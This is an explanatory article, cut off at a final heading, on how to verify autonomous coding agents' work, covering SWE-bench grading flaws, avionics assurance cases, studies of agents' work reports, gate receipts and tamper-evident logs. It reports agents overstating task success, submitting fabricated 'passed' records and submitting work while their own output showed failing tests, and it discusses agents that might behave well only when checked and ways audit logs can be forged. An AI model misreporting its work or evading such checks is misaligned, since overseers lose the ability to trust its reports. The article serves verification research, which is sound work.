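# Verifying the Work of Autonomous Coding Agents with Evidence at Each Stage of Development

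## What does it mean to verify a coding agent's work?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a body of code, edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a task. Verifying its work means establishing, from records that someone other than the agent can check, that the software does what its specification requires. The same system often writes the code, runs the tests and reports that the job is done, and that report can be wrong. In Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in 44% of them.

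### One task, from request to merge

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a single task. The harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs its commands, sends the model the user's request along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", even if the file doesn't exist or isn't any good.

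The code itself lives in a repository, a collection of files together with the history of changes to them. Each saved change is a commit, and each commit has a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so two people who quote the same hash mean the same version. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions. Here is part of a real one, from Django, a Python framework for building websites:

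```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

Django had been letting usernames end in an invisible line break. In Python's regular expressions, `$` matches at the end of a text or just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end.

A developer who wants this change in the shared version of the code opens a pull request, a proposal that others can read and comment on. Accepting it is called merging. The repository usually has a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. A test for the Django fix would submit a name with a trailing line break and check that the code rejects it. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that runs the test suite and other checks automatically when someone proposes or merges a change, normally on a machine other than the author's.

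Software passes through eight stages on its way to users:

| Stage | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Specification | Someone states what the software must do, and sets acceptance criteria: checkable conditions that the finished work must meet |
| Plan | A person or an agent decides what to change and in what order |
| Code | The agent edits the files |
| Test | The agent, CI or a person runs the program and compares its behaviour with what they expect |
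| Review | A person or another model reads the diff and raises objections |
| Merge | The change enters the shared version |
| Release | A build system packages the code and users receive it |
| Operation | People use the software, and its operators measure how it behaves |

In practice the early stages blur. An agent may write code, run tests and revise its plan several times inside one loop.

### Claims, evidence, gates and oracles

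A claim is a statement an agent makes about its work, such as "tests pass" or "done", before anything independent supports it. Evidence is a recorded result that is relevant to a stated claim and that someone other than the claimant can check. A test log that the agent typed out itself does not qualify because it gives others no recorded result to check. Even a genuine log of passing tests for the login page is not evidence for a claim about payments. The result must also come from the exact version of the code being judged.

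*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) turns the idea into rules for agent work. Each source of evidence has a fixed list of properties it can establish, and the system rejects evidence offered for any other property. For example, a unit-test runner cannot establish that a person with authority approved a release, nor can a list of software components establish that the software meets its requirements. A passing result does not cancel a failing one for the same claim. Koch presents this as a design with reference code and does not claim that it works better in production.

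A gate is a point in the workflow that work may pass only if it meets stated conditions. For example, many teams require a successful CI run before merging. A gate is fail-closed if it blocks work when evidence is missing or unclear.

The oracle is whatever determines whether the program's behaviour is right. In most tests it is an assertion, a line of code that states the expected result. It can also be an older version of the program whose output the new version must reproduce, or a person looking at a screen. If the expected result is wrong, a test can be worthless even if it runs a thousand lines of code.

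Verification, in the strict sense, means checking whether the code meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the result is what the user needed. Suppose a specification requires a customer list to be sorted by first name. An agent can do that flawlessly, with tests that confirm it, yet leave a sales team that looks people up by surname worse off than before. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, make the same point about aircraft software, which might satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function because those requirements did not accurately reflect what the aircraft system needed. More tests written from the same requirements would not reveal the mistake, since they would be based on it too.

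### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check makes a false acceptance when it passes wrong work and a false rejection when it refuses right work. The counts in this table are invented, for a check that judges 200 patches (a patch is a diff that someone proposes to apply):

| | Check passes it | Check refuses it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work is right | 108 | 12 (false rejections) | 120 |
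| Work is wrong | 20 (false acceptances) | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The check rejects 10% of the right patches (12 of 120) and passes 25% of the wrong ones (20 of 80). Someone who merges whatever passes needs to know the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which here is 20 of 128, or about 16%. That share depends on the agent as well as on the check. If a weaker agent gets only 40 of 200 patches right, the same check passes 36 right patches and 40 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted patches are wrong. If an agent gets 180 right, the share falls to 3%. A "false acceptance rate" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it is a share of the wrong patches or of the accepted ones.

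The table is also hard to fill in, because someone needs a more reliable method than the check under study to determine which patches are correct. That method is usually closer human inspection or a larger set of tests, and both are sometimes wrong.

### What testing and checking cannot do

A test runs the program on one input, or one sequence of inputs, and checks the result. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need roughly 10^22 years to try them all. A test suite can cover every input only when there are few of them, as with a function whose answer depends only on a single byte, which has 256 possible values. Otherwise the suite covers only a sample, and for any sample, some incorrect program gives the right answer on every tested input. Passing the tests therefore doesn't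 prove that a program is correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports an example from SymPy, a Python algebra library. An AI-written patch passed the tests set for it, but a further test, with a complex number as a coordinate, showed that it did not raise an error that the human developer's fix did raise.

A tool that analyses the code instead of sampling its behaviour avoids this limit, but it cannot give a correct answer for every program. Suppose a checker could take any program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it outputs 0. We could then write a program D that runs the checker on D's own source code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers "outputs 0", D outputs 1, and if it answers "does not output 0", D outputs 0. Either answer is wrong, so the checker cannot exist. A checker for specifications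 in general cannot exist either, because "outputs 0" is a specification. Alan Turing proved the first result of this kind in 1936, about whether a program ever halts, and Henry Rice extended it in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The proof rules out a checker that covers all programs, always answers and never errs, so practical proof tools handle only some programs or sometimes answer "don't know".

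### How SWE-bench grades an agent

Many published figures on coding agents come from SWE-bench or a benchmark built like it. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

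The agent gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the code as it stood before the fix, and must return a patch. It cannot see the tests while it works. The grader applies the patch, adds the test files from the human developer's pull request, and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the issue is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they catch regressions, meaning behaviour that the patch breaks. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, so a partial fix scores the same as no patch (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026).

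The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. By February 2026, the top score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness. The two percentages cover different task sets, but the screening alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

This kind of grading can accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* points out that the grader runs only the test files that the human pull request modified. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something those files don't test. False rejection is also common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or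 description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem but picks another name fails. The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 Verified tasks, because the auditors chose tasks that a model struggled with, but the 82 flawed tasks they found are about 16% of the full set, so at least that share is flawed.

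OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit led to an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of those tasks have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined a related benchmark and found that 25 of 98 tasks had a test that relied on a name or path the agent could not infer. The ranking of agents was robust to removing the affected tests, but scores within repositories shifted. A flawed benchmark can apparently still be tolerable for ranking agents but inaccurate for measuring how often each one succeeds.

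One remedy is to test the grader before using it. In Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks written by practising engineers, the grader must give the reference solution a score of 1.0 and the untouched repository 0. Nearly half of the tasks also include lazy or deliberately deceptive patches that the grader must classify correctly. Work can earn partial credit unless it has certain failures that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3% on tasks that Pigott selected for difficulty.

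### Older models: avionics and assurance cases

The aviation industry has asked for evidence at each stage of software development for decades. Its main guidance document, DO-178C, was first issued in 1982, and the current version dates from 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers its use in *AC 20-115D* (2017). The FAA describes the guidance as a set of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that the objectives have been met. The objectives cover planning, development, verification, and dealings with the certifying authority.

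The number of objectives that apply depends on the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical, and Level E has no objectives. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Counts vary slightly, and Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* gives 63 for Level C.

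DO-178C gives almost no reasons why meeting its objectives should make software acceptable. At NASA, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the missing reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its evidence and states the argument's context and assumptions. At Level D, the top claim, that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety, depends on two others: that the high-level requirements faithfully refine what the wider system requires of the software, and that the executable code satisfies those requirements. The evidence for these claims consists of named documents, such as test procedures and test results. Holloway and Graydon often found no explanation of why that evidence was enough and had to write in a trivial one.

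Holloway also sorted the 71 Level A objectives by their role in the argument. Only 21 directly concern whether the software is correct. Another 36 concern how much confidence the rest deserves, and 14 set the context. The requirement that tests execute every statement in the code belongs to the second group. A program can be correct even if its tests skip some lines, but a reader has more reason to believe it is correct if the tests run them all. A record that CI ran an agent's tests on a separate machine is evidence of the same kind, because it gives a reader more reason to trust the test result.

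## Can an agent's own report that it has finished be trusted?

An agent's report that it has finished can't be trusted without a check. In three studies from October and November 2026, most of what agents reported was right, but errors were common enough that someone who accepts every "done" will regularly accept broken or unfinished work. Sometimes the report is inaccurate, such as when an agent claims a fix that its own log contradicts. In other cases the report is accurate, but the work is still wrong because the tests passed without catching a bug.

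### Reports that do not match the work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' reports with the logs of the work behind them. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 reports about actual work. One author checked the claims in each report against the log, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of those, 62 contained only one unfaithful claim and 57 contained three or more.

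"Unfaithful" claims include those that the log contradicts and those that go beyond what the log establishes, so some of them may have been true. Sampling error alone puts the figure anywhere from roughly 33% to 42%. Yang and colleagues present it as a description of their sample, not as a rate for coding agents in general. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs.

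In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that "this ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only after that, and found that it discarded every SQL statement because each one began with a comment. The agent had made its claim after editing the code, without checking that the edit had any effect.

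Yang and colleagues categorized the errors using a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had conceded were wrong after a user challenged them.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the pull request had not changed |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 |
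| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without any test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. They also overrepresent errors that users can notice, since every case began with a user's objection. These reports contain a notable amount of genuine evidence. The 225 tests passed, and the production service was healthy. But under Koch's rule, that a source of evidence counts only for the properties it can establish, neither fact would support the claims the agents made.

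In the 286 cases that Yang and colleagues could trace, sorting out a challenged claim took, on average, 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of the agent responding and running commands. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, and a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the user's own reading and typing. They include finishing the work that the agent had wrongly called finished, so they overstate the time added by the false report itself.

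The team also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log, following a guide based on the four categories. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The team also supplied the labels for the test and acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share errors, so an independent test could well give lower figures.

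FaithDetector checks the report against the log, so it would pass a truthful statement that all tests succeeded even if the tests missed a serious bug.

### Work that nobody checked

In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) asked the simpler question of whether the agent ran any check after its last edit. They used every transcript of VS Code Copilot's agent mode on Khan's workstation at Intel, which covered 45 sessions of real work between April and October 2026. They split the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent changed code in 893 episodes.

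A rule-based classifier then searched each of these episodes for a check after the last code edit. The rules were broad enough to count compiling the code, running the changed script, or opening the page in a browser. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks it found. The classifier found no check in 224 episodes (25.1%).

To measure the classifier's precision, Khan inspected 30 random episodes with each label, without any other information about the result. The label "unverified" was right in 25 of 30 (83.3%) and "verified" in 29 of 30 (96.7%). The corrected estimate adds the correctly flagged episodes to the unchecked ones that the classifier missed:

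0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

About 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without a check, with a 95% interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. The interval is wide mainly because each audit covered only 30 episodes. An early version of the rules gave a raw figure of 42.1% because it missed many of the informal ways the agent tested its work.

The agents also kept to-do lists. Of 322 items that an agent marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the marking. Khan and K S give no interval for this figure and did not audit it separately. A simple binomial calculation gives 52% to 63%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the items come from one person's sessions and are not independent. The to-do figure is probably higher than the episode figure in part because an agent can mark several items complete and then run one check at the end, which counts for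 the episode but is too late to count for the items.

Two flaws bias the measurement in opposite directions. The classifier recorded whether a check had run, not whether it had passed, so even a failed check counted as proof. The transcript also omits any tests the developer ran by hand outside the agent. Khan and K S carried out the study to motivate a tamper-evident log of agent activity. Their results show how often one developer received work with no evidence attached, but not how much of that work was broken, since an unchecked edit may still be correct.

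### Twenty requests in a row

For that, someone has to grade the work with tests the agent can't see. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) does this for agents that receive one request after another with no feedback in between. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made. Language models wrote the request descriptions from the developers' tests, and three models from different companies had to agree that each one was sufficient.

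The agent receives each request in a new conversation, along with the code as it stood after the previous request. When the agent submits its work, a separate grader runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request arrives whether or not the tests passed. A silent miss is wrong work that an agent submits as complete and that nothing flags.

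A chain counts as complete if the code passes every hidden test after request 20. Cuadron and Gupta, both of Amazon, ran ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, with eight attempts per chain. On average the models completed 51% of chains, ranging from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The average was 39% under a stricter count, in which every request must pass at its own step and no test that has passed may later fail. On a subset of 58 chains, none of three alternative harnesses raised completion for any of the four models tried.

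The abstract contrasts the 51% with a 95% success rate on "requests taken one at a time". Much of that drop is expected because all 20 requests in a chain must succeed. If each request succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per request, about 82% of chains succeed, and reaching 90% requires about 99.5% per request.

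Cuadron and Gupta never define the 95%, and their results contain several per-request figures that differ a lot:

| What counts as success on a request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| It passes its tests, starting from the developers' own code | 93.2–96.5%, depending on the model |
| Nothing fails, in a chain where nothing has failed so far | About 94–97%, depending on the model |
| Nothing new fails, over all requests and models | 91.4% |
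| Its tests pass and no failure from an earlier request remains | 66–84%, depending on the model |

The abstract's figure fits the second row best. The averages calculated from each model's published predictions are about 95.4% for that row and 94.4% for the first. The last row is much lower because an early mistake counts against every later request until the agent repairs it. An agent that made one error at request 3 and never corrected it would score badly even if it did everything else perfectly.

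Under the strict measure, which counts only flawless chains, a roughly constant failure rate predicts each model's results to within three percentage points. The models fail on about 3% to 6% of requests and don't get noticeably worse as a clean chain grows longer, but the chance of at least one failure builds up over 20 requests. The main completion figure of 51% is higher than the strict one because it also counts chains that broke but had recovered by the end.

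Some of the failures are probably due to flaws in the benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta had one model label 4,787 failed requests and a second model re-run the doubtful ones. This process attributed 795 of the failures, about 17%, to a hidden test that was stricter than the description or in conflict with it. No human has reviewed the descriptions yet. The projects are also small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the first chain. The exact percentages may not carry over to a large commercial codebase, though failures will still compound there.

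### Building on a silent miss

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents struggle later in a chain because agent-written code is hard to build on. They gave each model the same request on two foundations, the developers' code and the model's own, after both had passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time on the developers' code and 95.9% on its own. Across eleven models, the success rate on agent code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, and averaged about one point lower. These results suggest that agent code that passes the hidden tests is nearly as good a base as human code. They don't cover cases where a model failed to produce a passing foundation. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects had no passing foundation at all.

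Code that contains a silent miss is a worse base. For five models, the next request failed its own tests 4% to 17% of the time after a verified request, and 22% to 30% of the time after a miss. Part of the gap has nothing to do with the broken code, because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. For three of the models, Cuadron and Gupta therefore ran the same requests again from the developers' code:

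| Model | Next request fails after a silent miss | Same request fails from the developers' code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

Two of the three intervals exclude zero, so the damage looks real, though its size is uncertain. It also tends to last, since only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain passed again. Those that did usually recovered within a request or two of the failure.

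Agents often complete the new request but break something older. Regressions made up 44% of the first failures in a chain of requests, and 85% of those regressions broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain. In 38.5% of first failures, all of the new request's tests passed, so testing only the new feature would have missed the failure.

In a typical example, from a chain built from cleo, a Python library for command-line programs, GPT-5.6 handled request 8 by adding three decorators (short markers placed above a function). Two of them could each register a command when used alone. Request 9 was to make all three work together on one function. The agent checked the history for behaviour it should preserve, saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", which was its own previous work, and concluded that there was nothing to protect. It redesigned the decorators,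 ran the 41 visible application tests, which all passed, and reported that implementation and validation were complete. The new hidden test also passed, but two tests from request 8 now failed and kept failing to the end of the chain.

### When agents check finished work

Agents in BOBA-Bench ran a test program before 97% of submissions, but a passing run added very little evidence that the work was correct. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to agents testing what they wrote instead of what they were asked to write.

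In a separate review, each of the ten models then judged 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong implementations that an agent had submitted, and each was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. The reviewer was not told which model had written the code. It could write and run tests, and had to accept, reject or abstain.

On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted nearly everything, including 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models rejected more of the wrong work, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. These three accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models'.

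Claude Opus 5.5 was best at telling correct implementations from wrong ones, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong ones and rejected 7.8% of the correct ones. At those rates, if it reviewed 100 submissions of which 95 were correct, it would catch about one of the five wrong ones and reject about seven of the correct ones.

This sample is hard because every wrong implementation had already got past its author, so obvious mistakes are presumably rare. Even so, the results contrast sharply with FaithDetector's. A model that can read the log can often tell when a report claims too much, but the models in this experiment could hardly tell whether the finished code was right.

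### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much the agents gain from being told they were wrong. After each failed request up to the nineteenth, the agent got one chance to repair its work in a new conversation. This conversation contained the original request and a message that external verification had failed, without describing the problem.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1.1 points for GPT-5.6 to 22.1 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models the interval included zero. The repairs also did some harm, raising the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point by 3 to 9 points, probably because the agent had to rediscover its own code before changing it.

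The information in the message seems to matter more than a second look at the code. In related runs with three models, starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message did not help. When the message named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses in one round, compared with 16.8% for the bare message. Repeating the bare message for up to four rounds raised that to 28.8%.

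An outside check can also reject correct work by mistake. In a further experiment with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random. Rejecting one in ten lowered completion by at most two points compared with a perfect check, but rejecting half removed most of the check's benefit.

The main experiment is a favourable case because the message came from hidden tests that the original developers had written. A team that has just asked for a new feature usually has no such tests. The 8-point gain therefore shows what an agent can do with a dependable verdict, but the experiment does not show how a team without those tests could get one.

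### Mistakes or deception?

None of these studies establishes that an agent deliberately misled anyone. To establish that, a researcher would have to show that the agent had information that its claim was false and made the claim anyway in order to mislead. Comparing reports with logs, searching for missing checks and running hidden tests can detect a wrong or unsupported report, but they don't show why the agent made it.

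Some cases do look worse than a simple oversight. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 silent misses from five models. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output named a test that later failed in grading, and that test was still failing the last time it appeared in the output. The agent submitted its work anyway. It may have been concealing the failure, or it may have dismissed the failure as old and unrelated, which agents do in some of the published transcripts, at times correctly.

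Other evidence points away from deliberate cheating. Cuadron and Gupta searched 26,355 records of agents at work for attempts to defeat the grader, and confirmed none. In 2026, a set of small assays on models from several vendors found that agents rarely took a shortcut and then reported the task as done. Small assays can easily miss rare behaviour. They also don't explain the silent misses, which can happen without a shortcut. In the cleo case, the agent was wrong even though it had read the history, done the work and tested it.

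The difference between ordinary mistakes and deliberate cheating matters when choosing a check. Ordinary mistakes don't depend on whether the agent is being watched, so a check that catches them in a trial should also catch them in daily use. An agent that cheated on purpose might behave well wherever it expected a check, and benchmark error rates would then be too low.

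## When does a result count as evidence about the code being shipped?

A result counts as evidence about the code being shipped if it meets the six conditions in the Assurance Spine, Koch's design for deciding when agent work may move to the next stage. The result must exist, address the claim, come from the exact version being shipped and still be current. Its source must be able to establish what the result is meant to show, and no other result may contradict it.

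Suppose an agent has changed an online shop's refund code and claims that a refund can never exceed the original payment. Each row below describes evidence that would be acceptable if not for one fault.

| Condition | Evidence that fails only this condition |
| --- | --- |
| The result exists | The agent's record says the refund tests passed, but nobody ran them |
| It addresses the claim | The tests that passed check that the customer gets a refund email |
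| It comes from this exact version | The refund tests passed on the code as it stood before the agent's last edit |
| It is still current | The refund tests passed on this exact code, but the payment provider has since changed how it rounds amounts |
| Its source can establish it | A tool that checks code formatting lists "refund limit respected" among its results |
| Nothing contradicts it | The refund tests passed once and failed once on the same code |

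### Real results about the right code

Agents sometimes make up results. *Nidus* (2026), which describes a system for AI-assisted engineering, reports that an agent submitted records marked "passed" for features it had never tested. The fix was a single command that runs the tests, computes a hash and submits the evidence, so the agent can't submit a result without running the tests.

A real result may still be about something other than the claim it is meant to support. Koch requires each piece of evidence to list the claims it supports. That makes a mismatch easier to spot, but someone still has to read the test to know whether it exercises the refund limit.

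The harness or CI ties a result to a version of the code by storing a hash of that code with the result. Even a tiny change in the code gives a completely different hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the stored hash matches the hash of the code about to ship, the tests ran on that code, provided whoever recorded the hash did so honestly.

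Jarmak points out that a commit hash identifies the tested code only when the working folder has no uncommitted edits. An agent that edits two files, runs the tests and commits only one of the files has tested code that no commit contains. The test record therefore needs to identify the state of the working folder as well as the commit.

Identical code can behave differently when something around it changes. Koch lists changes to the requirements, environment, tools, data and hardware among those that can make a result out of date. If a record doesn't show everything a result depended on, Koch treats the gap as a reason to check more, not as a sign that nothing has changed.

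Repeating every check after every change is safe but slow. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) introduces a tool that ties each result to a hash of the module under test and everything that module imports, directly or indirectly. If the refund code imports a currency library, a change to the library makes the refund results stale, but a change to the search page does not. On five public repositories, hashing only the module under test missed 23% to 68% of the results that a change had made stale. Hashing the whole repository missed none but meant repeating every check. With the import-based hash, 7.9% to 81.9% of the checks needed repeating. These figures leave out dependencies that don't appear in import statements, such as the payment provider in the table.

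*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) applies the same principle to objections from code review. Its system, REVAL, attaches executable checks to an objection and uses dependency information to decide when to rerun them. If the dependency information is correct, this selective rerunning gives the same answer as running all the checks every time.

### Sources, contradictions and the sufficiency formula

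Koch calls the list of properties that a source can establish its profile, and keeps it where the agent cannot edit it. A signed build record, for example, can establish how someone produced a package but not that the software meets its requirements. Evidence establishes a property only if the evidence names the property and the source's profile allows it:

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

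Here e is a piece of evidence, properties(e) is what it is offered to establish, and Cap is the source's profile. The evidence for a claim c is sufficient when

Req(c) ⊆ ⋃ TrustedProps(e), taken over every e that supports c and passed,

and no evidence for c reports a failure or an error. In words, every property the claim requires must appear among the trusted properties of at least one passing result, and nothing may contradict the claim.

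Suppose the refund claim requires two properties: the limit holds, and the code uses no library with a known security flaw. A test runner can show that the limit holds, and a security scanner can check the libraries. If the scanner never ran, the evidence is insufficient even when the test record also lists "no known flaws", because the test runner's profile doesn't include that property.

The rule about contradictions stops an agent from running an unreliable test ten times and submitting the one run that passed. It would also have applied to some of the silent misses that Cuadron and Gupta examined, where the agent's own output still showed a failing test. The drawback is that a flaky test, one that passes or fails at random on the same code, blocks the work until someone fixes the test or records an exception. The rule also depends on failures staying on record, so Assay keeps every failed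 run.

### Gate receipts

A sufficient set of results still has to match the code and the rules at the moment of the decision. In Koch's design, the gate works like this:

1. Before checking starts, the system freezes the requirements, the acceptance criteria and the policy. An agent that fails a check cannot relax the criteria and try again in the same cycle.
2. It hashes the code and compares that hash, and the hash of the policy, with those stored in each piece of evidence.
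3. It sorts the claims into admitted, rejected and stale.
4. It writes a gate receipt, a record of the decision and the reasons for it. The receipt also contains the hashes, the risk level, the state of each claim, and any approvals or exceptions.
5. Immediately before the merge or release, it checks again that the code, the policy and the approvals still match.

The last step catches changes made after the decision. If a manager approves a release in the morning and the agent adds a commit at noon, the approval does not cover the code being shipped. When someone waives a requirement, the receipt records the result as "waived" instead of "pass".

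### Hash-chained logs

Receipts and test results are useful later only if nobody has altered them. A common protection is a hash-chained log, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 1 records that the refund tests failed, and entry 2 records an edit and includes the hash of entry 1. If someone later changes "failed" to "passed" in entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 2.

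To hide the change, the forger has to put a new hash in entry 2, which changes entry 2's own hash, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone with full control of the log can do this. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that replaying the chain detects a changed entry unless the forger can recompute everything after it. But a forger cannot change a hash that someone has already copied somewhere the forger doesn't control.

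Cutting entries off the end of the chain is even easier because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains for the audit log of a biosecurity screening system, the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect the cut, someone has to keep the latest hash and the number of entries elsewhere.

| What happens | Chain alone | Chain plus an up-to-date hash held elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits an earlier entry and leaves the rest | Revealed | Revealed |
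| Someone edits an entry and recomputes the rest | Hidden | Revealed |
| Someone cuts off the latest entries | Hidden | Revealed |
| Someone shows different versions of the log to different people | Hidden | Revealed |
| The harness never records an event | Hidden | Hidden |
| The harness records something that never happened | Hidden | Hidden |

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final entry, which has no successor. Storing a summary hash for each finished batch of entries made tampering there detectable too. Conflicting versions of the log were detected only after the system published those summary hashes on a public blockchain. The whole system took about 48 microseconds per event, so speed is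 not a reason to avoid using such a system.

Omitted and invented events are harder to deal with. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had aider, a coding-agent harness, keep a hash chain over its own record, and then made it record events falsely. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

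Some records have gaps even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of its 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this reason or a similar one.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps because they kept a second record outside the harness. It logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then checked each record against the other, which exposed all 28 false records. In a further test on 84 runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the program detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms. Groups of three people who read the records carefully and decided by majority did much worse, flagging 37% of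 altered records and 10% of clean ones.

The second record omits the text of a run's last tool output because the harness never sends it back to the model, so only the exit code (a number that indicates success or failure) remains. An operator who controls both records could falsify them, although the model provider's stored copies of the calls would expose a change to the model traffic. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, so the study doesn't cover agents that work for days.

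Missing records weaken some claims more than others. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. One email shown to have gone out without approval contradicts the claim that the agent followed the policy, even if half of the other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records cover every such email, and if they don't, the verdict is "undecidable". The same applies to a claim that every merged change passed its tests.

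### How stale results break working code

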